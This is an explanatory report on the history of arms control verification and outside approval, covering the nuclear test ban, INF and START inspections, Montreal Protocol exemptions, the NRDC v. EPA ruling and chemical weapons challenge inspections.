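The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, well short of the two-thirds needed for approval. Opponents argued that small secret tests might escape detection and that the United States might one day need to test its aging warheads to be sure they still worked. Russia had ratified the treaty by 2000. In October 2023, President Vladimir Putin said Russia could withdraw its ratification because the United States had never ratified, and parliament passed a law withdrawing it that month, according to the reference article *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Russia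 remained a signatory.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until 44 specified states ratify it. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) counted eight that had not. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia later became the ninth missing state when it withdrew its ratification, though it remains a signatory.

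### Renewed testing threats, 2025 and 2026

At the end of October 2025, President Trump said he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Some people thought he meant nuclear explosions, and others thought he meant missile tests. Lewis and Stein (2025) note in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests the weapons, and that it already does so in many ways. Russia also threatened to resume testing. Lederer (2026) reports in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that Trump accused Russia and China of conducting tests, which both deny.

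The old argument about muffling nuclear tests in cavities has also returned. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, October 1, 2026) describes an American experiment with conventional explosives, meant to improve detection of the muffled tests China is alleged to be carrying out. An inspection might help settle the allegation, but nobody can request one until the treaty takes effect.

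Other states continue to join, and Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reported in September that a 179th country had recently ratified. The CTBTO still trains inspectors for on-site inspections it does not yet have the power to conduct, and in 2025 it confirmed Namibia as a future host for its inspection work (CTBTO (2026)). Funding shortages now threaten the monitoring network, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026).

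### Did states give up only tests they no longer needed?

The 1974 treaty supports this most clearly. Both sides had time to finish their largest tests first, and more accurate missiles later reduced the need for very powerful warheads. *30 years later* (Hall, 2026) recounts that France and China announced before the comprehensive ban that they needed final tests. Both stopped in 1996. The United States had tested more than any other country and had the most data to fall back on. Experts interviewed in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) warned that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and could catch up.

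Military need explains the timing less well, because some governments stopped testing while their weapons designers still wanted to continue. Two Soviet tests leaked radioactive material in February 1989, and the protest movement that followed helped close the test site in Kazakhstan. In July 1992 President George H. W. Bush planned to continue with up to six tests a year, but Congress imposed a moratorium that autumn. The Soviet Union may have given up little in its own moratorium of 1985 to 1987, even though the United States went on testing for all 19 months of it. The Soviet Union still carried out 61 explosions from 1984 through 1987, compared with 62 by the United States.

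Having less need to test has also not been enough to make states accept a binding ban. The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty seven years after the last American test, and China has announced no test since 1996 but has not ratified the treaty. Under a moratorium, a government can resume testing without notice, and foreign inspectors have no right to visit.

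## American and Soviet inspectors at each other's missile plants

In the summer of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union began stationing inspectors at each other's missile plants under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had signed on December 8, 1987. That same summer, American and Soviet technicians first measured explosions at each other's nuclear test sites. The two countries' earlier arms agreements had relied on satellites and other remote sensors, according to *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019), published by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR.

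The treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Neither country could make or flight-test them, and each had three years to destroy its existing ones. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 and the United States 846, according to the National Security Archive (2019). The Soviet military supported these unequal cuts because the American missiles in Europe could reach Soviet targets very quickly, although many officers opposed giving up the shorter-range weapons.

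### How Gorbachev changed the Soviet position

The dispute began in 1977, when the Soviet Union started deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile that could carry three warheads 5,000 kilometers. NATO decided in 1979 to put comparable American missiles in Europe while offering to negotiate, and in 1981 Reagan proposed that neither side have any. Soviet negotiators walked out in November 1983 as the American missiles arrived, and talks resumed in March 1985, the month Gorbachev took power.

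At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev and Reagan agreed in principle to keep 100 warheads each on the longer-range missiles, with none in Europe, and to allow some on-site inspection. But Gorbachev made the deal conditional on limits to Reagan's missile defense program. He dropped that condition in February 1987, and in July he agreed to eliminate the missiles worldwide.

Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev gave some of the reasons in a memorandum on February 25. He argued that Reagan was politically weak and had less than two years left, so only a major Soviet initiative could produce any agreement in time. He also expected the Soviet Union to lose goodwill in Europe when it resumed nuclear testing the next day. Before Reagan left office, Gorbachev wanted a second treaty to halve both countries' long-range arsenals, and he gave up a good deal to keep talks moving. He even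 agreed to destroy 239 new SS-23 missiles, although the Soviet side put their range at 400 kilometers, below the treaty's threshold.

The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Overview of the INF Negotiations* (1988), an official American history, credits American persistence and allied unity instead. Both explanations can be true, because without the American deployments Gorbachev would have had much less to gain from a ban. But the Soviet records suggest that he wanted inspections to build trust for larger agreements, and American pressure alone does not explain that aim.

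### The American retreat from "anywhere" inspections

In March 1987 the United States proposed what may have been the most intrusive inspections yet put forward in arms talks. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts*, each side would station about 200 people at six to 14 of the other's facilities. Each could also demand a short-notice visit to any suspect facility, and the other could not refuse. An American official acknowledged that Soviet inspectors could in principle ask to visit CIA headquarters, but said the United States would then ask to visit the KGB's.

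The United States scaled back this demand for challenge inspections in late August. Time reported that some hard-liners had seen the demand as a way to make the Soviet Union reject a treaty. The FBI, the CIA and some NATO allies objected because they feared Moscow would accept. A Pentagon official said the idea of Soviet inspectors walking through an American missile plant "drove our people up the wall".

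The Reagan administration's public explanation was that a complete ban needed less inspection. This is partly right, because inspectors have to count warheads if each side may keep 100, whereas under a ban a single missile proves a violation. But a ban does not make a hidden missile easier to find. According to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's history, officials also weighed the benefits of suspect-site inspections against giving Soviet inspectors access to sensitive facilities and private property.

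In a speech a week after the signing, included in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988), Reagan's arms control adviser Paul Nitze said that only inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal, offered hope of guaranteeing that the Soviet Union had hidden no missiles. But he said that giving Soviet inspectors the same right was against American interests. He thought the risk of hidden missiles was tolerable because the Soviet Union could not test them or train troops to use them without being detected, and they would have little military value without testing and training.

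Sources disagree about how close Moscow was to accepting the original demand. The National Security Archive writes that the Soviets accepted it, to the Americans' surprise, and that in April Gorbachev offered Secretary of State George Shultz more verification than Washington was ready for. But the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency records that the Soviet delegation's draft treaty, presented two weeks later, left out suspect-site inspections. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported in August that Soviet negotiators had never accepted the American terms. In June they were asking instead for the right to inspect American military bases abroad.

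Gorbachev had probably accepted the principle before his negotiators accepted any text, so the United States withdrew its demand without finding out whether the Soviet Union would have signed a treaty that included it. The Americans were reluctant anyway. When Marshal Sergei Akhromeev offered that December to let inspectors count the bombs on each bomber, as part of a future treaty on long-range weapons, Nitze replied, "We cannot agree to that." The United States later retreated similarly on chemical weapons inspections.

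### Inspections at declared sites

The final treaty limited inspectors to places the two governments had declared, 133 in the Soviet Union and 31 in the United States, according to International Information Programs. They could make several kinds of visit:

- Baseline inspections, in the first 90 days, checked each side's declaration of how many missiles and launchers it had and where they were.
- Elimination inspections let them watch the other side burn, blow up, crush or cut apart its missiles.
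- Close-out inspections confirmed that a site had stopped its banned work.
- Short-notice inspections checked that no missiles had come back to current or former sites.

Each country could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, for a total of 185. Inspectors named the site only a few hours before they reached it. Soviet negotiators had first assumed that inspectors would only count what their hosts showed them, but they eventually agreed to let inspectors look inside any structure or container at the site large enough to hide a banned missile, stage or launcher.

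Britain, West Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands agreed to admit Soviet inspectors to the American missile bases on their territory, and East Germany and Czechoslovakia agreed to admit American inspectors to the Soviet bases on theirs. The two governments judged the results themselves, without an international body, and took disputes to a joint commission.

### The gates at Votkinsk and Magna

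The treaty let each country keep up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants for as long as 13 years. This "portal monitoring" was used for production plants because baseline and short-notice inspections did not cover them. The Americans went to Votkinsk, a closed city about 1,000 kilometers northeast of Moscow, where the Soviet Union had assembled SS-20s. The Soviet team went to Magna, Utah, where the Hercules company had made rocket motors for the Pershing II, one of the banned American missiles. Both plants were still making missiles or parts that the treaty allowed.

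After both sides agreed to a total ban on production, American negotiators thought they no longer needed to monitor factories. The Soviet Union revived the idea in October 1987 because two missiles were hard to tell apart. Votkinsk was assembling the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty permitted, whose first stage looked like that of the SS-20. Their canisters were also similar in size and weight. The clearest differences were that the SS-25 had three stages instead of two and a second stage 3.07 meters long, compared with 2.87 meters for the SS-20.

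The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of an official history, describes what the inspectors could do. They watched the gates day and night and patrolled the perimeter, but they could not enter the plant. At Votkinsk, the American inspectors could weigh and measure any railcar big and heavy enough to carry a banned missile, and use an imaging machine to see the length and diameter of the missile inside its canister. Eight times a year, they could choose a canister and have it opened to look at the missile. The Soviet inspectors at Magna could stop, weigh and measure vehicles above a certain size.

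The most serious dispute was over the imaging machine, an X-ray system called CargoScan. On March 1, 1990, a railcar carrying a missile left the Votkinsk plant, and Soviet officials, who objected to how CargoScan operated, refused to let the Americans scan it. The two sides agreed to keep the railcar in a building inside the American compound while their governments discussed the problem. On March 9, Soviet officials announced they were taking it away. The Americans photographed the railcar and had the canister opened, but two more missiles left that day without being scanned.

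The inspectors had no power to keep a missile at the plant, so they could only record and report the refusal. Secretary of State James Baker protested officially, and experts from both countries spent five days at the plant and settled the technical objections. CargoScan was working by the end of March, almost 21 months after the first inspectors arrived (Federation of American Scientists).

The hosts also controlled the inspectors' movements. An American nurse at Votkinsk described 30 people confined to about 2.5 acres, who had to ask a day in advance to leave, often did not get permission, and always had an escort when they went out.

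### START and New START

Gorbachev got his treaty on long-range weapons only after Reagan had left office. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in July 1991, limited each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers carrying 6,000 warheads, as counted under the treaty's rules. It came into force in December 1994. It needed more inspection than the INF Treaty, as Nitze had said in 1987, because it limited weapons instead of banning them. The U.S. State Department's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* contains the detailed inspection rules.

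The INF inspections ended in 2001, when the 13 years ran out, but START kept American inspectors at Votkinsk until it expired in December 2009. Its successor, New START, took effect in February 2011 and had no resident inspectors. Russia only had to give 48 hours' notice before a new long-range missile left the factory.

New START limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each could make 18 inspections a year, compared with 28 under START. Ten could be at bases with deployed weapons, where inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads. The host could cover the warheads so inspectors could count them without learning their design. The other eight were for weapons not deployed. The two countries carried out 328 inspections in all.

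### Fixed limits and new designs

None of these treaties gave either country a veto over the other's new weapons. The INF Treaty defined the banned missiles by range and launch method, and each government could build anything outside that definition without asking. At Votkinsk the Americans could check that a canister did not contain an SS-20, but they had no say over how many SS-25s the plant made or how good they were. The treaty also allowed each side up to 35 launchers for research rockets in the banned range, provided it gave notice of launches and used the rockets only to test other equipment.

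New START allowed both countries to modernize and replace their weapons within its limits. If one thought the other was developing a new kind of strategic weapon, it could raise the question in a joint commission, but the treaty did not require the other side to stop work in the meantime. In November 2019 Russia showed American inspectors its Avangard, a maneuverable hypersonic weapon carried on a long-range missile. The missiles that carried Avangard counted towards Russia's limits, and Russia deployed the weapon the next month.

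The United States and the Soviet Union influenced each other's weapons while they were negotiating the INF Treaty. The Soviet Union agreed to give up its SS-23s during those talks, but the limits were fixed once the two countries signed.

### The end of inspections

The INF Treaty remained in force for 18 years after its inspections ended. In that time the United States accused Russia of developing a banned cruise missile, but American inspectors had no right to inspect Russian sites. The treaty lapsed on August 2, 2019, six months after the United States gave notice that it was withdrawing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019).

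New START's inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the coronavirus pandemic and never resumed. In August 2022, when the United States wanted to restart them, Russia exempted its sites from inspection. Ritter (2022) reports Russia's complaint that the United States was demanding access while denying it to Russian inspectors. Russia said Western sanctions made it difficult for its inspectors to travel.

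President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023. Ukraine had recently attacked Russian bases for long-range bombers, and he said it was absurd for NATO countries to ask to inspect such bases while helping Ukraine strike them. The treaty had no provision for suspension, and the United States called the move legally invalid but could not reverse it. Russia said it would keep to the treaty's numerical limits. The United States responded to the suspension by withholding some of its own data. A collection from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), by a longtime critic of New START, treats Russian noncompliance with both treaties as a single pattern that has helped Russia's nuclear forces grow.

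New START expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake agreement to do nothing drastic for six months while the United States and Russia talked. Russia had offered to observe the treaty's limits for a year if the United States did the same. But Kommersant reported in August that Washington had shown no interest, preferring a "better" agreement that included China, and that no talks were under way. In September the Kremlin said talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

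Trump, Putin and Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19 to discuss nuclear risks but reached only modest agreements. China has little reason to accept limits yet, because it has just over 600 warheads while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000 (Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026)). The three countries are due to discuss risk reduction further, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

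## Exemptions under the Montreal Protocol

The missile treaties fixed their limits in advance and left each government free to act within them. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, goes further. After a chemical's phase-out date, a government may make or import only the amount that the other member states approve. The United States and Russia both requested this approval for years, in some cases for their rocket programs.

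Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can cause skin cancer and cataracts. The chemicals that damage it include chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans; halons, used to put out fires; the solvent methyl chloroform; and the pesticide methyl bromide. The Montreal Protocol required developed countries to stop producing and importing halons by January 1994, CFCs and methyl chloroform by January 1996, and methyl bromide by January 2005. Developing countries had later deadlines.

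The treaty limits production and "consumption", which it defines as production plus imports minus exports. It does not limit use, so anyone holding a stockpile from before the deadline could keep using it. Governments report their own figures, and no international inspectors visit the factories. The UN Environment Programme's *Report of the Tenth Meeting of the Open-Ended Working Group* (1994) records that one delegate wanted inspections and sanctions as strict as those for nuclear material. At the same meeting, an adviser said there was no practical way to tell recycled chemicals from new ones, because a producer could contaminate new material to make it look used. He did not think this mattered much, since developed countries would soon be making almost no new material.

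### From nomination to license

An exemption goes through four steps:

1. Companies apply to their own government, which decides which requests to pass on. For most chemicals, it must nominate a use at least nine months before the parties meet.
2. The treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, a standing body of experts, reviews the nomination with the help of specialist committees. It may question the government, and it recommends an amount at least three months before the meeting.
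3. The parties decide at their annual meeting, usually by consensus. They can approve the request, reduce it or refuse it.
4. The government licenses particular companies to produce or import the approved amount.

In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) takes the last step. EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2002) explains that the agency must wait for the parties' approval and may then license less than they approved, but not more. The United States submitted its request for 2003 in January 2001, so users had to know their needs about two years ahead.

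The parties set the exemption test for most chemicals in 1992, in UNEP's *Decision IV/25*. A use is "essential" only if it is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and if no acceptable alternative is technically and economically feasible. Even then, the parties should allow new production only if users have taken all economically feasible steps to reduce use and emissions, and existing stocks cannot meet the need.

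Most of what passed this test was CFC propellant for asthma inhalers. The United States received exemptions covering 4,263 tonnes of CFCs for 1996 and 92 tonnes for 2010, the last year it had one, according to UNEP's *Essential-use exemptions approved by the Meetings of the Parties*.

### Rocket motors, halons and Russian aerospace

A few of the exemptions were for strategic programs. American contractors used methyl chloroform to clean and bond parts of the Space Shuttle's solid rocket motors and the Air Force's Titan rockets, which launched military satellites. The parties approved about 60 tonnes a year from 1996 to 2001.

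From 1999 to 2001 the rocket programs used only 28.3 of the 176.4 tonnes approved, and the parties let the United States carry the rest forward until it ran out or safe alternatives were in place. Because the United States had asked for a large margin early, its rocket programs no longer depended on the annual vote. For 2003, EPA allocated 9.8 tonnes to the Shuttle and 3.4 tonnes to Titan.

American law also lets the president authorize production of halons and one CFC for national security if no adequate substitute exists. But *42 USC 7671c* allows this only to the extent that it is consistent with the Montreal Protocol, so Congress left the treaty's approval procedure in place even for national security.

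Armed forces relied heavily on halons, which can put out a fire in an aircraft or armored vehicle without wrecking the equipment. They dealt with the 1994 ban mainly by using stockpiles. UNEP's *Executive Summary of the 1993 Report of the Halons Technical Options Committee* (1993) notes that the American, British, Russian and Swedish militaries did not ask for exemptions and planned to rely on "banked" halon, which users had stored or could recover from old equipment. NATO had helped its members' armed forces agree on this. The committee estimated that the bank of halon 1301, one of the main types, could maintain existing equipment for at least 40 years.

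Other users did apply for exemptions for 1994, but the panel rejected every request. The applicants had asked for less than 200 tonnes of halon 1301, while retiring equipment would release about 5,400 tonnes for recycling that year. In UNEP's *Decision V/14*, the parties agreed that no new production was necessary.

Russia changed course in July 1994, when its delegate told the other parties that it could not recycle its banked halons and would have to keep producing for "certain strategic uses". He mentioned about 450 tonnes for 1995, though he thought the final figure might be lower. The treaty's secretariat replied that the deadline for 1995 requests had passed, and the working group recommended approving nothing for that year. This was the closest the parties came to refusing a strategic use, and Russia had already announced that it would keep producing. Russia later used the regular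 procedure and received exemptions for 352 tonnes for 1996, falling to 90 tonnes for 2000, and none after that.

Russia's aerospace industry also needed CFC-113, a solvent. The government applied in April 2006, several weeks late, which left the panel too little time for a full review. The parties still allowed 150 tonnes for 2007 but, in UNEP's *Decision XVIII/8*, asked Russia for more technical information, including why it could not use existing alternatives. Russia had already cut its use from 241 tonnes in 2001 to 160 tonnes in 2006. It later gave the panel a plan to stop using CFC-113 by 2016, according to UNEP's *Decision XXIV/4*, and received its last exemption, 75 tonnes, for 2015.

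The panel had some influence, because Russia had to explain its rocket industry's needs to foreign experts and follow a timetable it had drawn up with them. But the parties gave Russia time to find substitutes and never made it stop a launch program.

### The methyl bromide dispute

Methyl bromide was a much harder test. Farmers injected it into the soil before planting to kill insects, worms, weeds and fungi, and no single substitute killed all of them. American law originally required production to end in 2001, but in 1998 Congress barred EPA from ending it before 2005, the date in the treaty.

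In 1997, the parties agreed on a separate, looser test for methyl bromide. Under UNEP's *Decision IX/6*, a use is "critical" if losing the chemical would cause a "significant market disruption" and the user has no feasible alternative. As with essential uses, the parties should also consider emissions and existing stocks, and developed countries must show that they are researching alternatives. The panel reviews all of these conditions except market disruption, which the nominating government judges.

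American production and consumption of methyl bromide in 1991, the baseline for the phase-out, was 25,528 tonnes. For 2005, the first year of the ban, the United States asked to exempt about 10,000 tonnes, or 39 percent of that baseline. The parties deadlocked over the proposed exemptions in November 2003 and had to call a special meeting, according to *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), the D.C. Circuit's ruling on the dispute that followed.

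At that meeting, in March 2004, the parties approved American uses of 8,942 tonnes. Of this, 7,659 tonnes, or 30 percent of the baseline, could be new production or imports, and 1,283 tonnes had to come from stocks. The *1987 Montreal Protocol* (1987), as later amended, also set a 30 percent ceiling for 2003 and 2004, so the start of the ban had not lowered the limit on new American supply.

The United States had also wanted approval for several years at once. In its draft, in UNEP's *Annex III*, it requested 7,659 tonnes of new supply again for 2006 and 7,148 tonnes for 2007. The parties put off that idea and kept the decisions annual.

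The approved uses show how broadly governments interpreted "critical". UNEP's *Annex II* lists 2,865 tonnes for American tomato fields, 1,834 for strawberry fields, 207 for turf and just under one tonne for smokehouse ham. Britain received 1.64 tonnes for traditional cheese stores. The United States received nearly two-thirds of the new production and imports the parties allowed for 2005.

That November the parties raised the American total to 37 percent of the baseline. Pesticide Action Network, a campaign group that opposed the exemptions, complained in *U.S. Muscles Montreal Protocol on MB Limits* (2004) that American consumption would rise in the year it was supposed to end.

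After that, the exemptions fell quickly, as these figures from EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information* show.

| Year | Requested (% of 1991 baseline) | Approved (% of 1991 baseline) |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 39 | 37 |
| 2007 | 29 | 26 |
| 2009 | 19.5 | 16.7 |
| 2011 | 9.4 | 8.1 |
| 2013 | 2.5 | 2.2 |

For 2016, the parties approved 235 tonnes, less than 1 percent of the baseline, for California strawberries and dry-cured pork. After subtracting leftover material and some stocks, EPA licensed 141 tonnes. The United States has received no critical-use exemption for any later year.

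The parties seldom cut American requests by much. From 2005 to 2013, they approved about 91 percent of what the United States asked for, so most of the decline came from smaller requests. EPA had become strict about which applications it supported. EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2015) explains that for 2016 the agency turned down Florida tomato growers, California walnut growers and golf course superintendents, among others, because it judged that they had feasible alternatives.

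It is hard to say how much of this strictness was due to the outside veto. Better alternatives would have reduced demand anyway. But without the annual review, EPA would have had less reason to make growers document their research into alternatives, and the growers would have had less reason to switch. The veto's effect is also hard to separate from other causes in the case of West Germany's requests to make restricted weapons.

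### Uses that need no approval

The treaty leaves one large use of methyl bromide entirely to governments. Exporters and customs authorities fumigate logs, fruit and other goods to stop pests from crossing borders. The amounts they use for this "quarantine and pre-shipment" treatment do not count towards the treaty's limits and have no separate cap, and no panel reviews them.

Each government largely decides which treatments qualify as quarantine or pre-shipment. In the United States, quarantine treatments follow the requirements of the Department of Agriculture or the National Plant Board. Pre-shipment treatments must take place within 21 days of export and meet official requirements of the importing or exporting country, according to EPA's *Methyl Bromide*. By 2016, American strawberry growers therefore needed the consent of almost every government in the world to use methyl bromide, while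 a company fumigating logs for quarantine could use it without that consent.

The quarantine exemption is there for a good reason. An invasive pest can do great damage, and port inspectors cannot wait two years for a vote. But the exemption also means that the treaty never fully phased out methyl bromide, and a government could interpret "quarantine" broadly. UNEP's *Decision IX/7* makes a much smaller exception, letting a government use up to 20 tonnes in an emergency after only notifying the secretariat. The panel reviews the case afterwards, which seems a better way to handle urgency than exempting a whole category of use from the limits.

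### NRDC v. EPA

The American exemption for 2005 led to a lawsuit over whether the parties' decisions were law in the United States. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), which had installed seismic stations around the Soviet test site in 1986, sued EPA over its rule for that year.

EPA had kept to the tonnages the parties approved, but NRDC complained that the agency had ignored the conditions attached to them. The parties had said that governments should take existing stocks into account, and American companies seemed to hold at least as much methyl bromide as the critical-use allocation for 2005. EPA still allowed the full 7,659 tonnes of new supply, would not disclose the size of the stocks, and let non-critical users draw on them. An expert for NRDC estimated that the new supply would cause more than ten deaths and more than 2,000 nonfatal skin cancers.

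In August 2006 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for EPA. It held that the parties' decisions were "not 'law'" under the Clean Air Act, the statute that carries out the treaty, and that federal courts could not enforce them. The treaty left the parties to decide later which uses to permit and in what amounts. The judges called this an "agreement to agree" and thought the later decisions were political commitments for governments to enforce through negotiation.

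They also had a constitutional reason for reading the statute this way. If the decisions were law, Congress would have given lawmaking power to an international body, or allowed other countries to help amend a treaty without the Senate's consent. The court's interpretation let it avoid deciding whether such a delegation would be unconstitutional. American negotiators had faced a different constitutional limit, on searches of private property, when they agreed to chemical weapons inspections.

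Judge Harry Edwards agreed with the result but wrote separately to stress that the court's narrow ruling did not settle whether an international tribunal's judgment would bind the United States if the country had promised in a treaty to accept that tribunal's rulings.

Some lawyers disagreed with the court. Cotter (2008) argued that the ruling itself violated the separation of powers, and Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006) questioned whether the parties' decisions were only political commitments.

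The ruling matters most for outside approval when an international body attaches detailed conditions to its consent. An American agency could ignore those conditions without breaking domestic law, although other governments could still object. In this case they did not object much. The parties approved exemptions for 2006 after EPA's rule took effect and never used the treaty's noncompliance procedure against the United States.

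A complete refusal would probably have had more force in an American court, because the treaty and the Clean Air Act both ban production unless an exemption applies. If the parties had approved nothing, the ban would have remained in American law, and no court would have needed to enforce their decision. It is less clear what a court would do if EPA licensed more than the parties had approved. EPA said in 2002 that it could not do this for essential uses, but the court's reasoning suggests that the approved figure might not be enforceable either.

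The procedure survived the ruling. EPA kept submitting nominations and staying within the approved totals, and in 2015 it described its annual rule as "honoring commitments" the United States had made. A government that wants to cooperate can therefore carry out an international body's decisions without a court order, but citizens may have no way to make an unwilling one do so.

### Why states accepted the procedure

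The availability of substitutes explains a good deal about whether states sought exemptions. By 1993 car makers were moving to a new refrigerant, and Lockheed had built an F-16 fighter almost entirely without CFCs or methyl chloroform. Substitutes did not have to be cheap. Even after Japanese producers lowered the price of the new refrigerant, it cost three to five times what CFCs had cost in 1986. By contrast, growers had fewer good alternatives to methyl bromide, and the United States fought for exemptions until it got them.

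Industry support grew as substitutes developed. DuPont, a leading CFC producer, announced that it would close its CFC plants in developed countries by January 1995 and concentrate on replacements. Makers of the new chemicals were running their plants below capacity and worried about recovering their investment, so they stood to gain from a government-enforced ban on CFCs. The methyl bromide industry had no similar gain to expect from a ban on its product, and it joined the lawsuit on EPA's side.

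Trade restrictions gave countries a reason to join and stay. The treaty bans members from trading the controlled chemicals with non-members and restricts imports of products that contain them, though a non-member that can show it complies with the limits may be exempt. By 1993 almost every country with a major industry making such products had joined, and the panel doubted that further restrictions would bring in many more. Members had also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with a CFC solvent, but the panel advised that customs officers could not reliably identify these goods.

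Poorer countries were given more time to comply, and a 1990 amendment created a fund, paid for by richer members, to cover the agreed extra costs of switching to other chemicals. These concessions help explain why nearly every country joined. Wide membership made the limits more useful to rich countries, whose own cuts would have achieved less if production had moved elsewhere. The concessions do not explain why the United States, which was paying into the fund, accepted outside approval.

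An obvious objection is that little was at stake. Giving up a solvent did not make the United States weaker than Russia, as long as something else could clean its rocket motors. Militaries also had decades' worth of halon in storage. *The importance of continuing to carefully manage the world's existing halon resources*, from an industry group, says that military users and airlines still depend on those stocks.

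This objection is largely right about security. When Russia thought new halon was strategically necessary, it said it would produce the halon whatever the other parties decided, and the United States asked for several times as much rocket solvent as it used. The objection is less convincing about money, because the United States kept to the approved tonnages even though some growers expected serious losses. But the parties had approved nearly everything the United States asked for, so they never found out whether it would have obeyed a damaging refusal.

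## Chemical weapons inspections, and the biological protocol that was refused

Unlike the Montreal Protocol, the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, sends inspectors to old weapons sites and ordinary chemical factories. It also lets any member demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. The United States accepted these rules, but in 2001 it rejected a milder set of inspections for biological weapons, and the negotiations over them collapsed.

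### From "anytime, anywhere" to managed access

In April 1984 Vice President George H. W. Bush took an American draft of the chemical weapons treaty to Geneva. It would have let inspectors visit any military or government-owned site at any time, without the host being able to refuse. Soviet negotiators objected that this would open nearly all of Soviet industry, which the state owned, while exempting private American companies. Some American officials seem to have supported the proposal because they expected the Soviets to reject it.

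In August 1987 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, agreed that the planned chemical weapons treaty should include challenge inspections with no right of refusal. That month the United States scaled back its demand for inspections "anywhere" under the INF Treaty. American agencies worried about what Soviet inspectors would see under either treaty. In July 1991 the United States, with Australia, Britain and Japan, proposed giving the host more time and control over access. Negotiators finished the chemical weapons treaty the next year on the basis of managed access.

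Britain had done much of the practical work. From the late 1980s it ran trial challenge inspections at its own military sites to find out whether a host could protect its secrets and still satisfy an inspector. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) describes a workshop for which John Walker, a British Foreign Office official, later summarized the lessons. The main one was that "no building is so sensitive that some form of access cannot be provided", as long as the host prepared carefully. Hosts did best when they were open about everything that was not secret, because inspectors were then more willing to believe them about the rest. But if a host was too helpful, inspectors suspected it of steering them.

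Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States have also held trials. These trials all used teams of about ten people, so they provide less evidence about inspecting a large site. The workshop's fictional case, a 700-acre chemical complex, called for 30 inspectors.

### The timetable of a challenge inspection

Under Article IX of the convention (*Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site), a state that accuses another of a violation sends its request for a challenge inspection to the OPCW's director-general and its 41-member Executive Council. The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and can do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty.

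Stopping the inspection takes the votes of three-quarters of all Council members, or 31, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part. If both sit on the Council, 31 of the other 39 members would have to vote against the inspection, so it goes ahead if nine of them don't. Under the test ban treaty, by contrast, an inspection needs votes in favor to go ahead.

The detailed timetable is in Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, gives Part X in full. Each time below is a deadline, counted in hours from the inspectors' arrival at the country's point of entry.

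| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before arrival | The OPCW tells the state which site the inspectors want to see |
| Hour 12 | The state starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| Hour 24 | The state accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another |
| Hour 36 | The state brings the team to the perimeter |
| Hour 108 | The state gives access inside the requested perimeter |
| 84 hours after access begins | The inspection ends, unless the state agrees to extend it |

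Hours 36 to 108 are for negotiating the perimeter. The state may propose a different perimeter, but it must enclose everything inside the one the accuser drew, so it can only keep the inspectors farther back. If the two sides still disagree after 72 hours, the state's version becomes final, but the state must still let the team inside the original perimeter. The timetable is shorter for sites the state has already declared.

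A government that uses all the time it is allowed therefore has five days between learning which site the inspectors want and letting them in. For the first 24 hours, nobody has to record what leaves the site. After that, the state may keep the log itself until the inspectors reach the perimeter. There they can watch the exits, look inside trucks that are leaving, and take samples of air, soil and waste water in a 50-meter band around the site. They may not search people or private cars.

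Five days is long enough to remove documents and small items, though probably not to hide a factory. Making nerve agents requires corrosion-resistant equipment that is hard to move, and their breakdown products can stay in soil and concrete for years. The negotiators could accept the delay partly because chemical weapons production leaves this kind of evidence.

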